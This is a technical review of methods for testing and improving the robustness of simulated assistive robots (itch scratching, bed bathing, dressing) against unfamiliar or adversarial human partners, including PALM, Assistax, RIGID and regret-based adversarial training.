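The encoder and the policy train at the same time, because the person moves differently as the robot improves. The full training loss adds two terms to L_pred: the PPO loss, with a weight of 0.1, and a penalty, with a weight of 1, for departing from the actions of an expert. The expert is the co-optimised robot that could observe the itch. He and colleagues found this imitation essential for scratching. It also ties the method to simulation, because with a real person there is no expert robot that already knows where they itch.

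A new person may still get a poor code, so PALM includes an update at test time. The robot first works with the person for 25 trials (2,500 steps, or 150 seconds) before it has adjusted to them. The program then makes one to five small adjustments to the encoder and decoder to reduce L_pred on the new recordings, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. This needs no reward signal, because the person's next movement shows whether each prediction was right. The policy network doesn't change, so the update can help only by giving the person a code that the policy already responds well to.

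The code also covers only four steps, or about a quarter of a second at 2,500 steps in 150 seconds. That may be enough to show which way an arm is moving, but a person who stopped helping five seconds ago produces the same four steps as one who has paused for a moment.

### Scores with familiar and new people

He and colleagues divide each reward by that of an oracle, a robot given hidden facts such as where the itch is, so a score of 1 matches the oracle. They compare PALM with a plain recurrent policy, which reads the history and outputs a movement without a separate encoding of the person, and with a variant that builds an encoding at every intermediate step of the history instead of only at the end. These scores exclude the test-time update.

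| Population | Partners | PALM | Plain recurrent policy | Code at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Familiar | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Line | New | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Whole arm | Familiar | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Whole arm | New | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Mixed activity | Familiar | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Mixed activity | New | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

In the line population, the plain recurrent policy lost about two thirds of its score with new partners, and PALM lost about one third. In both the line and the whole-arm populations, the method that scored best with its training partners scored worst with new ones.

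A small gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners can also mislead, because a policy may do poorly with both. In the mixed-activity population, the plain recurrent policy scored 0.18 with the partners it had trained with and 0.16 with new ones. PALM reached only 0.34 with familiar partners in that population. Adding modest differences in how much people move lowered its score more than moving the itch to an unfamiliar part of the arm did.

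The test-time update slightly raised PALM's scores with new people, from 0.48 to 0.51 in the line population and from 0.49 to 0.50 and 0.26 to 0.29 in the other two (a separate table gives 0.25 instead of 0.26). The standard deviation over three training runs was 0.08 in the line population and 0.01 to 0.02 in the others, so the gain in the line population is well within the variation between runs.

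Predicting actions may also contribute less to PALM's performance than the comparison suggests. When He and colleagues removed the prediction loss and kept the rest of the design, the score with new people in the line population was 0.50, marginally above the 0.48 for PALM before its update. In the whole-arm population, removing it lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.45. Both versions scored far above the plain recurrent policy's 0.25 in the line population, so much of that advantage must come from something other than action prediction. It may come from PALM's policy receiving the current observation directly, while the plain recurrent policy receives only the network's summary of it. Training the encoder and policy together clearly mattered, because the scores fell to 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11 when the researchers trained the encoder first, on recordings of expert robots, and then froze it.

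### Why labels and rewards made poor codes

Three established methods also build a code for the robot's surroundings or partner, but from different information. RMA (Rapid Motor Adaptation), developed for walking robots, first trains a network to turn known physical facts, such as friction and payload, into a code for the policy. It then trains a recurrent network to estimate that code from recent experience. LILI and RILI come from research on robots that influence their partners. LILI learns its code by predicting the next observation and the reward, while RILI predicts only the reward.

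To use RMA with people, He and colleagues had to decide which facts describe a person. In one version they gave RMA the position of the itch and, where it varied, the action penalty. In the other they gave each training person an arbitrary label. An arbitrary label contains no information about which people resemble each other, and even the position of an itch isn't enough to predict how the person will move. RMA separated the training people well, but it did not place people with new itches on the upper arm near the training people who also had itches there.

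A simpler task shows the problem more clearly. A two-jointed arm has to push a point-shaped "person" across a plane to a hidden target. When the robot makes contact, the person pushes at right angles to the direction of the target, so the robot can work out the target's direction from the push. The possible directions form a circle, so a good set of codes should form a ring. The researchers trained the robot with 36 people whose targets covered three quarters of the circle and tested it with 12 from the remaining quarter. PALM's codes formed a ring, unlike those from RMA, LILI, RILI and the plain recurrent policy, and its codes for the new people partly filled the missing arc. PALM scored 0.72 with familiar people and 0.38 with new ones, which rose to 0.43 after the test-time update.

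The researchers suspect that reward is too ambiguous a signal for LILI and RILI. The same low reward may mean that the robot is on the wrong side of the arm, that the person has turned away or that the trial has just begun. The methods also cannot update themselves with a new person, because there is no reward to observe outside the simulator. RILI was still among the better alternatives in the line population and fell behind only as the populations became more varied. These explanations are hypotheses that fit the pictures of the codes, and the study does not test them separately.

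He and colleagues repeated the held-out test with bed bathing. The person lies on a tilted bed, and a robot mounted on the nightstand has to clean a patch that extends 10 centimetres along the forearm and 150 degrees around it. Only the person knows where the patch is. The robot trained with 18 people and was tested with 6 new ones, whose patches lay in a held-out quarter of the forearm. PALM again did best with the new people, but by a smaller margin than in scratching. The researchers think a robot may do well by staying in contact with the forearm, as long as the person turns the arm to bring the patch under the tool. If so, the test provides little evidence of how well the robot would clean someone who does not know how to help.

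### How the division decides the result

The simulated people in PALM's test groups differed from those in training only in the location of the itch. They had the same body, learned by the same algorithm and pursued the same reward, so all of them tried to help. They were out-of-distribution partners, but they still closely resembled the people the robot had trained with. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to generate diverse and realistic human motion.

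The two versions of *Assistax* show how much test results depend on how the simulated partners are divided between training and testing. The original version had 434 simulated people across three tasks (scratching, bed bathing and lifting an arm back onto the bed). They were trained with three algorithms and up to nine disability settings, which limited the elbow's strength and range of motion. The robot trained with a random half of these partners and did about equally well with the other half. This is unsurprising, since a random split tends to leave every test partner with a close match in the training half.

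The revised version adds feeding and tooth-brushing and has 630 simulated partners per task, with different preferences. When the robot trained with only the five partners who cared most about speed, it earned clearly less reward with the other 625. Almost all of the difference came from the part of the reward that scores preferences. The robot could still do the task with a stranger, but not at the speed or with the force the stranger wanted. The difference shrank when the researchers trained the robot with more partners or drew them evenly from the whole population.

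*Assistax* also measures how performance changes when robot-human pairs that trained separately swap partners. In bed bathing, two pairs had average returns of 122.6 and 118.5, but after the swap the return dropped below 60. Each pair had learned a good way to wash an arm, but the two ways were incompatible. Such conflicts were fairly rare, and the researchers infer that their tasks don't need much coordination. In the arm-lifting task, the simulated person contributes little to success. Dressing probably depends more on coordination, but the benchmark omits it because the simulator handles cloth too slowly.

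To run fast, the simulator simplifies its physics by replacing bodies with basic shapes and ignoring collisions between parts that are unlikely to meet. In the original tasks, the person can move only three joints, at the right shoulder and elbow. Adding more partners of this kind varies what people want and how strong they are, but none can twist away from the robot or jerk their trunk forward.

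### Training with a whole population

If the gap comes from training with too few partners, an obvious remedy is to train with many. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested a version of this in competitive games. It built on an earlier finding by Gleave and colleagues that game-playing policies can fail badly against an opponent trained specifically to beat them. In one game, an opponent that was supposed to block the player's way won by falling over and curling into a ball. Practising against that opponent made the player robust to it, but a newly trained opponent exploited another weakness.

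In population training, one main player, the protagonist, faces n opponents that have the same type of network and the same goal but start from different random seeds. In each cycle, the program holds the protagonist fixed while each opponent learns to beat it, then holds the opponents fixed while the protagonist learns to beat them all. One opponent may find a weakness that another misses, and with enough opponents, the protagonist should be able to learn one sound strategy more easily than n separate tricks. Every player trains for the same number of steps, so the whole population needs n + 1 times as many training steps as the protagonist alone.

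Czempin and Gleave trained players by self-play, where a policy practises against itself, in a game called Laser Tag. Two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. An attacker needed on average fewer than 15 million training steps to beat a player that had trained for 25 million. They then trained players against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Attackers needed more steps to beat these players, and training against more opponents generally helped more, though the results were noisy. In Simple Push, a game about reaching one of two landmarks, training against more than two opponents brought no significant further benefit.

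For a care robot, the partners would be simulated people who share its reward. At the training times that Erickson and colleagues reported for a single policy, adding 80 partners who also learn would bring the total training time to almost a week for scratching and about 16 months for dressing, unless many machines shared the work. *Assistax* could shorten this, because it runs 30 million training steps in about 20 minutes, compared with 8.3 hours in *Assistive Gym*.

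The competitive results may not carry over to care. An opponent looks for weaknesses to exploit, whereas a partner who shares the robot's reward has reason to avoid them. Czempin and Gleave expect policies from cooperative settings to be easier to exploit, because those policies may have learned to depend on the other player's help. Different random seeds produced different habits in the simulated people of *Assistive Gym*, so training with a population of them could teach a robot several ways of cooperating, but would not expose it to anyone who fails to cooperate. The measure of success is also limited. The number of steps an attacker needs shows how hard a failure is to find, but does not measure how bad it is or how often a person would cause it by accident.

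### What an average conceals

All of these tests score robots mainly by average reward, which can favour a more dangerous robot. Suppose robot A earns 50 points in each of 100 trials, while robot B earns 60 in each of 99 trials and −500 in the one trial where it strikes the person. B ranks higher because its average is 54.4.

Robots with similar success rates can also treat people very differently. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) trained feeding robots in *Assistive Gym* with simulated people whose preferences about force and spillage the robot could not observe. An ordinary PPO policy succeeded in 98.8% of trials, and a robot that also predicted the person's movements and estimated their preferences succeeded in 100%. The average penalty for pressing too hard was −4.645 for the ordinary policy and −0.319 for the other. Another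 table in the study gives −18.581 for what appears to be the same ordinary policy, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is large either way. Each robot was trained together with its simulated person, so these figures do not show how either robot would treat a person it had not trained with.

A reward that includes a force preference may still not distinguish firm contact from dangerous contact. In *Assistax*, the simulated person prefers 1.5 to 3.5 newtons by default. The preference score is 1 within that range and exp(−(x − c)²/2w²) outside it, where x is the force, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. With c = 2.5 and w = 1, the score is 0.14 at 4.5 N and 0.002 at 6 N. A robot that already presses with 6 N therefore loses almost nothing more on this term by pressing with 60 N. In bed bathing, the task reward is given for any contact force above zero near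 the target, with no upper limit. A held-out test that adds up these terms could therefore miss an injury.

He and colleagues report no separate count of hard contacts for PALM. They acknowledge that it works best with people close to its training population and has no fall-back safety policy, meaning a separate behaviour, such as a slow retreat, for situations the robot cannot handle. They also expect it to fail with an adversarial person. The decoder's predictions should become much worse when a person does something far outside the training population, so a sharp rise in prediction error could trigger a retreat. The published policy has no such trigger and continues to act on whatever code the encoder produces.

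### Writing the difficult cases by hand

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrow a different approach from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, small checks that each pair an awkward input with the correct output, rather than judging a program by its average output on ordinary inputs. Knott and colleagues wrote similar tests for Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points.

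Some of their tests place the learned cook in an unusual state, such as holding the wrong object or facing counters full of stray dishes. Others give it an unusual partner, such as one who blocks the dispenser it needs or keeps trying to walk through the spot where it is standing. The most demanding tests require memory, because the partner stands still or moves at random and the cook has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work. The researchers wrote several variations of every test because small, seemingly irrelevant changes in position can alter what a learned policy does. They also watched and played with trained cooks to find situations they had not thought of.

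None of the cooks trained by deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. A planner the researchers designed by hand passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those with unusual partners and 75% of those that require memory, even though it has almost no memory. The tests could therefore be passed, and the failures were due to the learned policies. Starting training from more varied situations made the cooks more robust in the tests but lowered their average reward, so a designer who looked only at reward would have rejected the change.

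A test suite for a care robot could simulate a person who stops moving halfway, rests an arm across the robot's path or jerks at random, and check what the robot does within the next second. PALM's quarter-second window would probably be a handicap when the person stops halfway. Specifying the correct response is harder than devising these situations. Knott and colleagues kept only situations in which the right action was obvious. They found relatively few ambiguous ones, which they discarded, but such situations may be common in care. The right response to a dropped arm, for example, depends on why it dropped, so a test would have to accept several responses or specify one cautious compromise.

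Hand-written tests also cover only the situations somebody thought of, and Knott and colleagues stress that a perfect score would not prove a cooking agent robust. They could not rely on trials with real people instead, because people varied so much that the trials would have needed enormous samples. A computer could search for a partner that makes the policy fail, but they point out that an unrestricted partner can stand at the serving counter and block every soup delivery. The equivalent in care is a person who keeps the itchy arm behind their back. Every robot fails with such a partner, so a useful search has to restrict how the simulated person may move.

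## Searching for natural movements that make a policy fail

When He and colleagues (2023) let a simulated person move in any way that made a scratching robot fail, the person learned to hide the itchy arm. On their project page, they contrast this unlikely behaviour with a movement that could well happen in daily use, a small jerk of the arm that sent the robot flailing and spinning.

A search for the lowest possible reward may stop at the hidden arm and never reach the jerk. Training a policy to withstand strong attacks also often makes it perform worse when the attack is weak or absent, as *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) points out. Most users of a care robot would get that worse performance with little benefit in return.

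RIGID (Robustness via Generative Natural-Adversarial Optimization), a method by He and colleagues, instead restricts the search to movements that resemble normal ones, and repeats it for many degrees of resemblance. The results form a curve called the natural-adversarial frontier.

### Trading harm against naturalness

During the search, the robot's policy π_R stays fixed and a simulated person trains against it. Let π_H be the human policy that the robot trained with and π′_H a new one. The search should

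minimise R(π_R, π′_H) subject to D(π′_H ‖ π_H) ≤ δ

where R is the expected total reward of a trial, D is a divergence (a measure of how much the two people's behaviour differs) and δ is the upper limit on that difference.

In image recognition, researchers usually fix δ in advance, for example as a small change to the pixels. Nobody knows the right value for the movement of an arm. He and colleagues therefore turn the limit into a price, λ, and train the simulated person to

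maximise −R(π_R, π′_H) − λ D(π′_H ‖ π_H)

With λ = 0, abnormal movement is not penalised, and the person does whatever ruins the task. With a very large λ, the person copies normal behaviour and the robot does well. Values in between produce people who lower the reward while moving more or less as usual, and the method is mainly meant to find these people.

### How a classifier scores naturalness

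RIGID compares the two human policies by their movements, because the weights of their neural networks are a poor guide to how the two people move. It uses a classifier called a discriminator, which learns to tell the adversarial person's movements from a reference set of 40 recordings. Each recording lasts 100 steps, or 15 seconds, so the set contains ten minutes of assistance.

The adversarial person and the discriminator train in alternation. The person's policy gets one update to lower the robot's reward and look more normal, then the discriminator gets one update to tell the two kinds of movement apart. Its score d should be close to 1 for adversarial movements and close to −1 for reference movements, so it minimises

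E_adv[(d − 1)²] + E_ref[(d + 1)²]

where E_adv and E_ref are averages over the two kinds of movement. (The published equation also has an exponential in the second term, apparently a slip, since the accompanying proof drops it.)

If a movement occurs with probability p in the adversarial person's behaviour and q in the reference set, its ideal score is (p − q)/(p + q). This is 0 if the movement is equally common in both and 1 if only the adversarial person ever makes it. The person loses points in proportion to the square of this score, which encourages behaviour closer to the reference set. He et al. prove that this amounts to reducing the χ² divergence, a standard statistical distance.

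The naturalness of an adversarial person is the share of their movements that score below 0, which the discriminator classifies as reference movements. This test is fairly generous because the researchers gave errors on the reference recordings four times the weight of errors on adversarial movements, to keep the discriminator from focusing too heavily on the adversarial person. The ideal score then becomes (p − 4q)/(p + 4q), so an ideal discriminator would classify a movement as natural unless it was more than four times as common in the adversarial person's behaviour as in the reference set. A trained network only approximates this, and each value of λ has its own discriminator, so naturalness scores from different runs may not be on exactly the same scale.

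### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot scratches an itch for one of three possible human partners. One holds the arm out as in training, one jerks it slightly and one hides it. The last three columns give −R − λD for three values of λ.

| Partner | Reward R | Divergence D | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the arm out | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
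| Jerks the arm | 20 | 2 | −22 | −40 | −220 |
| Hides the arm | 0 | 10 | −10 | −100 | −1,000 |

The search selects the person with the highest number in each column. This is the person who hides the arm at λ = 1, the person who jerks it at λ = 10 and the person who holds it out at λ = 100. The selection changes at λ = 2.5 and λ = 40.

If the engineers had tried only λ = 1 and λ = 100, they would have found a useless failure at the first value and no failure at the second, with a large jump in naturalness between the two. RIGID searches for such jumps and tries more values of λ there. The midpoint between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale is 10, where the jerk appears.

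To draw the frontier, the program plots each person's naturalness against adversarialness, which is the loss of reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Say that the discriminator gives naturalness scores of 0 for hiding the arm, 0.6 for the jerk and 1 for holding it out. The rewards of 0, 20 and 100 correspond to adversarialness of 1, 0.8 and 0. Straight lines between the points enclose an area of

0.6 × (1 + 0.8)/2 + 0.4 × (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70

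A smaller area generally means a more robust robot. If the engineers improve the robot so that it earns 70 with the person who jerks the arm, the adversarialness of the jerk falls to 0.3 and the area falls to 0.39 + 0.06 = 0.45.

Most of the remaining area, 0.39 out of 0.45, lies to the left of the jerk, where movements are less natural. The area gives a failure at naturalness 0.1 the same weight as one at 0.9, even though the method is meant to set aside movements that people rarely make. He and colleagues advise looking at the whole curve, because a small area can hide an individual who triggers unsafe behaviour.

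The search can also miss part of the frontier. A fourth person who lets the arm drop, with a reward of 15 and a divergence of 6, would belong on the frontier because they do more harm than the person who jerks the arm and move more normally than the one who hides it. But no value of λ selects them, because they beat the jerk only if λ is below 1.25 and the hidden arm only if λ is above 3.75. Any search that adds two goals together with a fixed weight has this limitation, although random variation between training runs may find some of the missing cases.

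### From 54 training runs to one curve

In the real experiment, λ ranged from 0.00001 to 10. The search went as follows:

1. For each of three random seeds, the program picks six values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. It trains one adversarial person for each value, with 120 rounds of PPO and 4,800 simulated steps per round.
3. It calculates the naturalness and adversarialness of each person.
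4. It finds the two values of λ between which naturalness rises most. Training is noisy and naturalness does not rise steadily with λ, so the program compares the lowest and highest results within a sliding window.
5. It picks six new values in that interval for each seed and repeats the process, for three rounds in total.

This makes 54 training runs per curve. Each took 12 core-hours, so one curve took 648 core-hours, or about 18 hours on 36 processor cores. A task with cloth would take much longer. At the speed Erickson and colleagues reported for dressing in *Assistive Gym*, 54 runs of the same length would take about 19 days on one 36-processor machine.

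He and colleagues define adversarialness by the range of rewards they saw when they tried various movements in virtual reality. A total reward of −200 counts as 0 and −1,400 counts as 1, so −800 is 0.5. Anything below −1,400 also counts as 1, so the curve cannot distinguish a bad failure from a far worse one beyond that limit.

Each adversarial person trained for only about 576,000 steps, and reinforcement learning does not reliably find the worst behaviour. The failures on the curve did occur in the simulator, but a longer or luckier search might find worse ones at the same naturalness. The true frontier is therefore probably higher than the calculated one, and a small area under the curve might only mean that the search was weak.

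### Failures of a robot with a near-perfect score

The task was itch scratching in *Assistive Gym*, with the modified reward that penalises swinging and unnecessary contact. For simplicity, He and colleagues placed the itch at the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm. They trained a robot and a simulated person together, froze the person's policy and trained a new robot to assist that person. They call this standard training "vanilla RL", although the new robot also learned by copying the robot from the original pair, and the copying term had ten times the weight of the reinforcement-learning term.

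These robots succeeded nearly 100% of the time with their training partner, but the search found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, where the discriminator classified a large share of the person's movements as normal. The published examples include a robot hitting the person's head.

Two robots that differed only in their random seeds had visibly different curves, although both had almost perfect success rates. An engineer who trained several robots the same way could use the curves to pick the most robust one. This may be the most practical use of the method as it stands.

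### Checks with people

He and colleagues tested with human participants whether the curve encloses every failure a person could produce, and whether movements with similar naturalness scores look similarly natural to people.

To test the claim about failures, eight novices used the virtual-reality version of the simulator. They watched three successful trials by the original simulated person and then did something similar in their own way. One of the researchers also played a hostile user and tried to make the robot collide. All the resulting points lay below the curve, so for any level of naturalness, the search found a simulated person who lowered the reward more than the novices or the researcher did. The failures the researcher caused also tended to look exaggerated and unnatural.

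This is good evidence that the search beats manual testing, at least by a single expert, but it does not show that the curve is complete. The novices had no reason to do anything odd, and nine people can try only a small part of the ways arms can move. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the discriminator with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that measures the distance between two sets of recordings without a trained classifier. The new search did worse in some cases but also found failures that the original search had missed, which is direct evidence that the curve is incomplete. He and colleagues suggest combining several measures of naturalness, which seems sensible given how different the results were.

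They also conclude that the curve predicts performance in deployment, but the evidence for this is thin. In the virtual-reality study, the robot with the larger area also rotated unstably when the expert extended an arm, but the study compared only two robots.

Fifteen novices assessed naturalness by comparing movements from the search with similarly scored movements by the virtual-reality users and picking the one closer to the original simulated person. They found no large difference. However, they saw the original as a trajectory and each candidate as a single still image, so they could judge whether a pose looked normal but not whether the person got into it at a normal speed.

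Two smaller studies, with five novices each, used 30 pairs of trajectories:

- In one, the trajectories in each pair had similar naturalness but differed by more than 0.3 in adversarialness. Participants rated from 0 to 7 how well the robot achieved its goal and how much danger it caused.
- In the other, the trajectories had similar adversarialness but differed by more than 0.3 in naturalness. Participants rated how closely each resembled the original.

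He and colleagues report that the ratings agreed with the curve in both studies. But they calculated the danger score by subtracting the success rating from the danger rating, so a robot that stopped harmlessly short of the itch would also have scored as more dangerous than one that scratched it. Separate results for the danger question would have been better evidence about safety.

### Retraining on the failures

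Once the search has found a failure, engineers can add the person who caused it to the robot's training. He and colleagues manually picked the adversarial people who caused the lowest rewards at naturalness scores between 0.2 and 0.8. They then continued training the standard robot with these people in 15% of trials and the original person in the rest.

They compared the result with two methods that do not train on the failures. One was population training in the style of Czempin and Gleave, using three simulated people with different random seeds. The other was PALM, in which the robot infers what kind of person it is helping from the last few steps.

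| Training method | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population training | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retraining on found failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

Retraining reduced the area by a quarter without lowering the success rate. Population training reduced the area by only 7%, and the robot failed with about one in six normal partners. This result closely resembles the trade-off Liu and colleagues describe.

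In the table, PALM did worse than standard training on both measures, although He and colleagues write that the existing methods improve on standard training in area and that PALM gains robustness at the expense of performance. The table is more specific than their discussion, so the results do not support PALM as a defence against adversarial movement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PALM, which trained with itches anywhere on both arms, while the standard robot had to deal with only two points.

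The table also gives one value per method, with no measure of spread. Robots from the same training procedure can have noticeably different curves, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the search itself is partly random. The differences of 0.046 for population training and 0.038 for PALM could easily be noise. The drop of 0.157 after retraining is more convincing, although no control robot trained for the same additional time with only the original person.

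The retraining result is stronger evidence if the researchers searched for new adversarial movements afterwards. If they only replayed the old adversarial people, the smaller area would show only that the robot had learned to handle the cases it had practised. It might still fail on new ones, since players in Czempin and Gleave's work on competitive games who trained against one opponent remained vulnerable to another. In their paper on RIGID, He and colleagues say they used it to find each method's curve, and they plot a separate curve for the retrained robot. This implies a new search, but they never say so.

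If they did search again, the new curve also measures how vulnerable the policy remained after one round of repair. Its area of 0.473 is three quarters of the original, so a new set of adversarial people could still do a lot of damage. Repeating the cycle might reduce the area further or just move the failures elsewhere, and we can't tell which from a single round. Each new search would take another 648 core-hours.

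### Whose movements count as natural

All the naturalness scores depend on the reference set, which in this study came from simulated people who had learned to move by co-optimisation. A score of 0.8 means that a movement resembles what one simulated person does while helping one simulated robot. He and colleagues acknowledge this in the study's footnotes and limitations, and recommend using recordings of real people instead. Collecting ten minutes of recordings looks feasible even for an individual user.

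Individual recordings would matter most for people whose movements differ from the average. A violent jerk is normal for someone with frequent spasms, but a discriminator trained on people without spasms would score it as unnatural. The jerk would then appear at the far left of the curve, where an engineer might dismiss it.

The reference set also contains almost only successful trials, with no examples of how a person reacts when a robot starts to fail. Most people would flinch or push away an arm that was spinning near their face, but the discriminator was not trained on such reactions and would probably score them as abnormal. RIGID may therefore be good at finding the movement that starts a failure but poor at showing what happens next, including whether the person's reaction makes it worse.

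Another weakness is that the discriminator scores each moment separately, with no memory of earlier ones. A tremor or a slowly sinking arm may consist of poses that each look ordinary, even though their order and timing are unusual. A simulated person could in principle move through normal poses in an order or at a rhythm that no human body could manage, and still get a high score. He and colleagues note that the failures they found mostly depend on particular states, not on patterns over time. They left a discriminator for whole sequences to future work because it would make the adversarial person harder to train.

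*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent simulated care recipient that partly addresses both problems. The robots in the study either help a person stand up from a chair or lift the person and carry them elsewhere. A motion-capture system recorded six participants in twelve demonstrations of each task. For standing up, a second person imitated the robot's arms with two sticks. For lifting and carrying, participants worked with the real robot as it ran a scripted movement.

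Their discriminator compares pairs of successive body states, s_t and s_t+1, with the recordings. The simulated person earns a style reward of

−log(1 − D(s_t, s_t+1))

where D is higher for movements that look like the recorded ones. A pair of states shows how fast each part of the body is moving, which a single pose does not, though two adjacent moments are still too short to reveal a tremor or fatigue. A further reward encourages different versions of the same task. At the start of each trial the program draws a random code of four numbers, and the person earns more if a second network can work out the code from the way the person and robot move. Different codes therefore lead to recognisably different timing and posture.

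However, this simulated person always tries to cooperate, because the rest of the reward is for taking part in the task, for example by raising the head while standing up or holding the robot's handle during the transfer. Ban and colleagues also state that the model is not meant to represent how people recover from arbitrary robot behaviour. They filtered such interactions out of the demonstrations they collected for the robot to imitate and counted them as failures in the evaluation. An obvious next step would be to keep this discriminator and replace the reward for taking part with the negative of the robot's reward, as in RIGID. The search would then use movements from real people, but it would still lack examples of them reacting to a failing robot.

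*Learning to Assist* tests robustness more simply, by changing the physical limits of the simulated recipient after training. The helper coped well with altered load distributions and unexpected stumbles. The researchers chose the settings for these changes and did not use an adversary to search for the most harmful ones. RIGID seems to have been demonstrated on only one task, scratching an itch at one of two points, with no published curve for feeding, dressing or a physical robot.

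### Searching for failures that a better robot could avoid

Requiring natural movements is one way to exclude the person who hides their arm. Another is to check whether any robot could have done better. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) use this idea to train partners for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They argue that an adversary in a cooperative task should not be rewarded simply for low scores, because the easiest way to lower the score is sabotage.

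Their adversary maximises regret, the difference between the score a partner could have achieved and the score it did achieve with the learner. In the toy example, suppose the best possible robot would earn 100 with the person who holds the arm out, 90 with the one who jerks it and 5 with the one who hides it. The existing robot earns 100, 20 and 0, so the regrets are 0, 70 and 5. The search therefore selects the jerking movement without any penalty for unnatural movement.

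Chaudhary and colleagues also limit the partners that the adversary can choose. They first train a generative model on 100,000 recordings of simulated cooks working together, then freeze it. The adversary can only pick a code, which the model turns into a style of play. Because the model has learned only from cooperative cooks, it should be unable to produce deliberate sabotage. When they kept the model but replaced regret with a plain search for low scores, the adversary mostly chose useless partners, such as one who stood still in a corner, and the learner ended up worse than with regret.

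In an online study with 40 people, the learner trained with regret scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in the more complex of two Overcooked kitchens, but did not differ significantly from it in the other. This is a larger test with real people than RIGID has had, but nobody can get hurt in Overcooked, and the score measures only successful cooperation.

The method would have to change before it could work for care. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate the best achievable score by pairing each partner with a copy of itself. This works for two cooks, who can swap places, but a copy of the person receiving care cannot take the robot's place and hold the scratching tool. Engineers would instead have to train a separate robot for each candidate person, which would require much more training.

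The idle partner standing in the corner is also more important in care than in a game. A person who has fallen asleep or fainted will not help with the task, and no robot can earn much by assisting them, but it must still avoid hurting them. If the best robot would keep its distance and earn 0 while the existing one presses on the person and earns −500, a properly calculated regret would be 500. But the shortcut in Overcooked removes idle partners from the search, because a copy of an idle partner earns nothing either. A generative model trained only on cooperative people would also exclude them. Both restrictions make sense for improving teamwork, but a safety test should probably include idle partners.

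*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes earlier remedies for sabotage, including using a generative model to limit the search, as incomplete. Its method, Rational Policy Gradient, relies on opponent shaping, in which one learner influences how another learns, and is meant to prevent self-sabotage in any kind of adversarial training. Like Chaudhary and colleagues' method, it concerns cooperation in general and not physical care.

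### Finding many kinds of failure

A frontier shows only the worst failure at each level of naturalness, so it can leave out other failures caused by equally natural movements. If a dropped arm and a turned shoulder both score 0.6 for naturalness, only the more harmful one appears on the frontier, and an engineer who fixed that failure would still not know about the other.

Quality-diversity search keeps both, and He and colleagues name it as a possible way to speed up RIGID. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews how this search works for robots that interact with people. The paper opens with an invented example of a robot that helps with cooking. The user is supposed to empty a pot of boiling water but gets distracted, so the robot picks up the full pot, reaches too far for its motors and drops it. The user doesn't move strangely or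 mean any harm, but a user study in which everyone remembered to empty the pot would have missed the danger.

For a scratching robot, the search could work like this:

1. The engineers choose features in which the failures should differ, such as how far the arm drops and how fast. They divide each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells.
2. The program simulates some random movements and places each in the cell that matches its features.
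3. It picks a stored movement, changes it slightly and simulates the result.
4. If the new movement lowers the robot's reward more than the one already in its cell, or if the cell is empty, the program stores it.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the grid is well filled.

The search can therefore start from a slow drop that causes a mild failure and, through many small changes, reach a fast drop that causes a severe one. Purely random testing is much less likely to find the fast drop. Nikolaidis explains why with the example of objects placed at random in a room. The average distance between them is nearly always about the same, so extreme layouts almost never occur. Similarly, random changes to many joints would probably cancel out and rarely add up to a large movement in one direction.

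More advanced versions steer the changes towards cells where they are likely to improve the grid. They can also train a neural network to predict the outcome of a movement, so the program only has to simulate promising ones. This could save much of the computing time that RIGID spends training 54 simulated people from scratch. To keep the scenarios realistic, Nikolaidis searches within generative models trained on human-made examples, then repairs any result that breaks a fixed rule, such as a pot placed out of the robot's reach. Realistic arm movements would be harder to guarantee because they need a model of how people move, and there are hardly any reference recordings for such a model yet.

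## Dressing trials with people who move their arms

A few research teams have asked people to move their arms while a real robot pulled a sleeve over them. These trials expose the robot to real human movement and to cloth that stretches and catches as it would at home, both of which simulators model badly.

### How a sleeve passes force to the body

A dressing robot covers the arm as it works, whereas a robot that scratches an itch can usually see the arm. The elbow is the hardest part because the gripper has to change direction there, from along the forearm to along the upper arm, and by then the fabric may hide the joint. If the gripper turns too early, or the person bends the elbow a little, the sleeve can catch. The next movement then pulls the fabric against the arm instead of along it.

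A robot can hurt someone through a garment without touching them. Loose cloth passes on almost no force, but once it is tight, the person feels any further movement of the gripper or the arm. A low force reading is therefore a poor guide to the force a moment later.

In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) analysed the hazards of a two-armed robot that helps people into a jacket or surgical gown. They warn that an emergency stop, a common remedy for collisions, could harm the person being dressed. The stopped gripper still holds the garment, so a person who keeps lowering an arm pulls against it harder and harder. Their requirements for the robot include tracking the limb through movements of 200 millimetres in either direction.

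### Systems built for still arms

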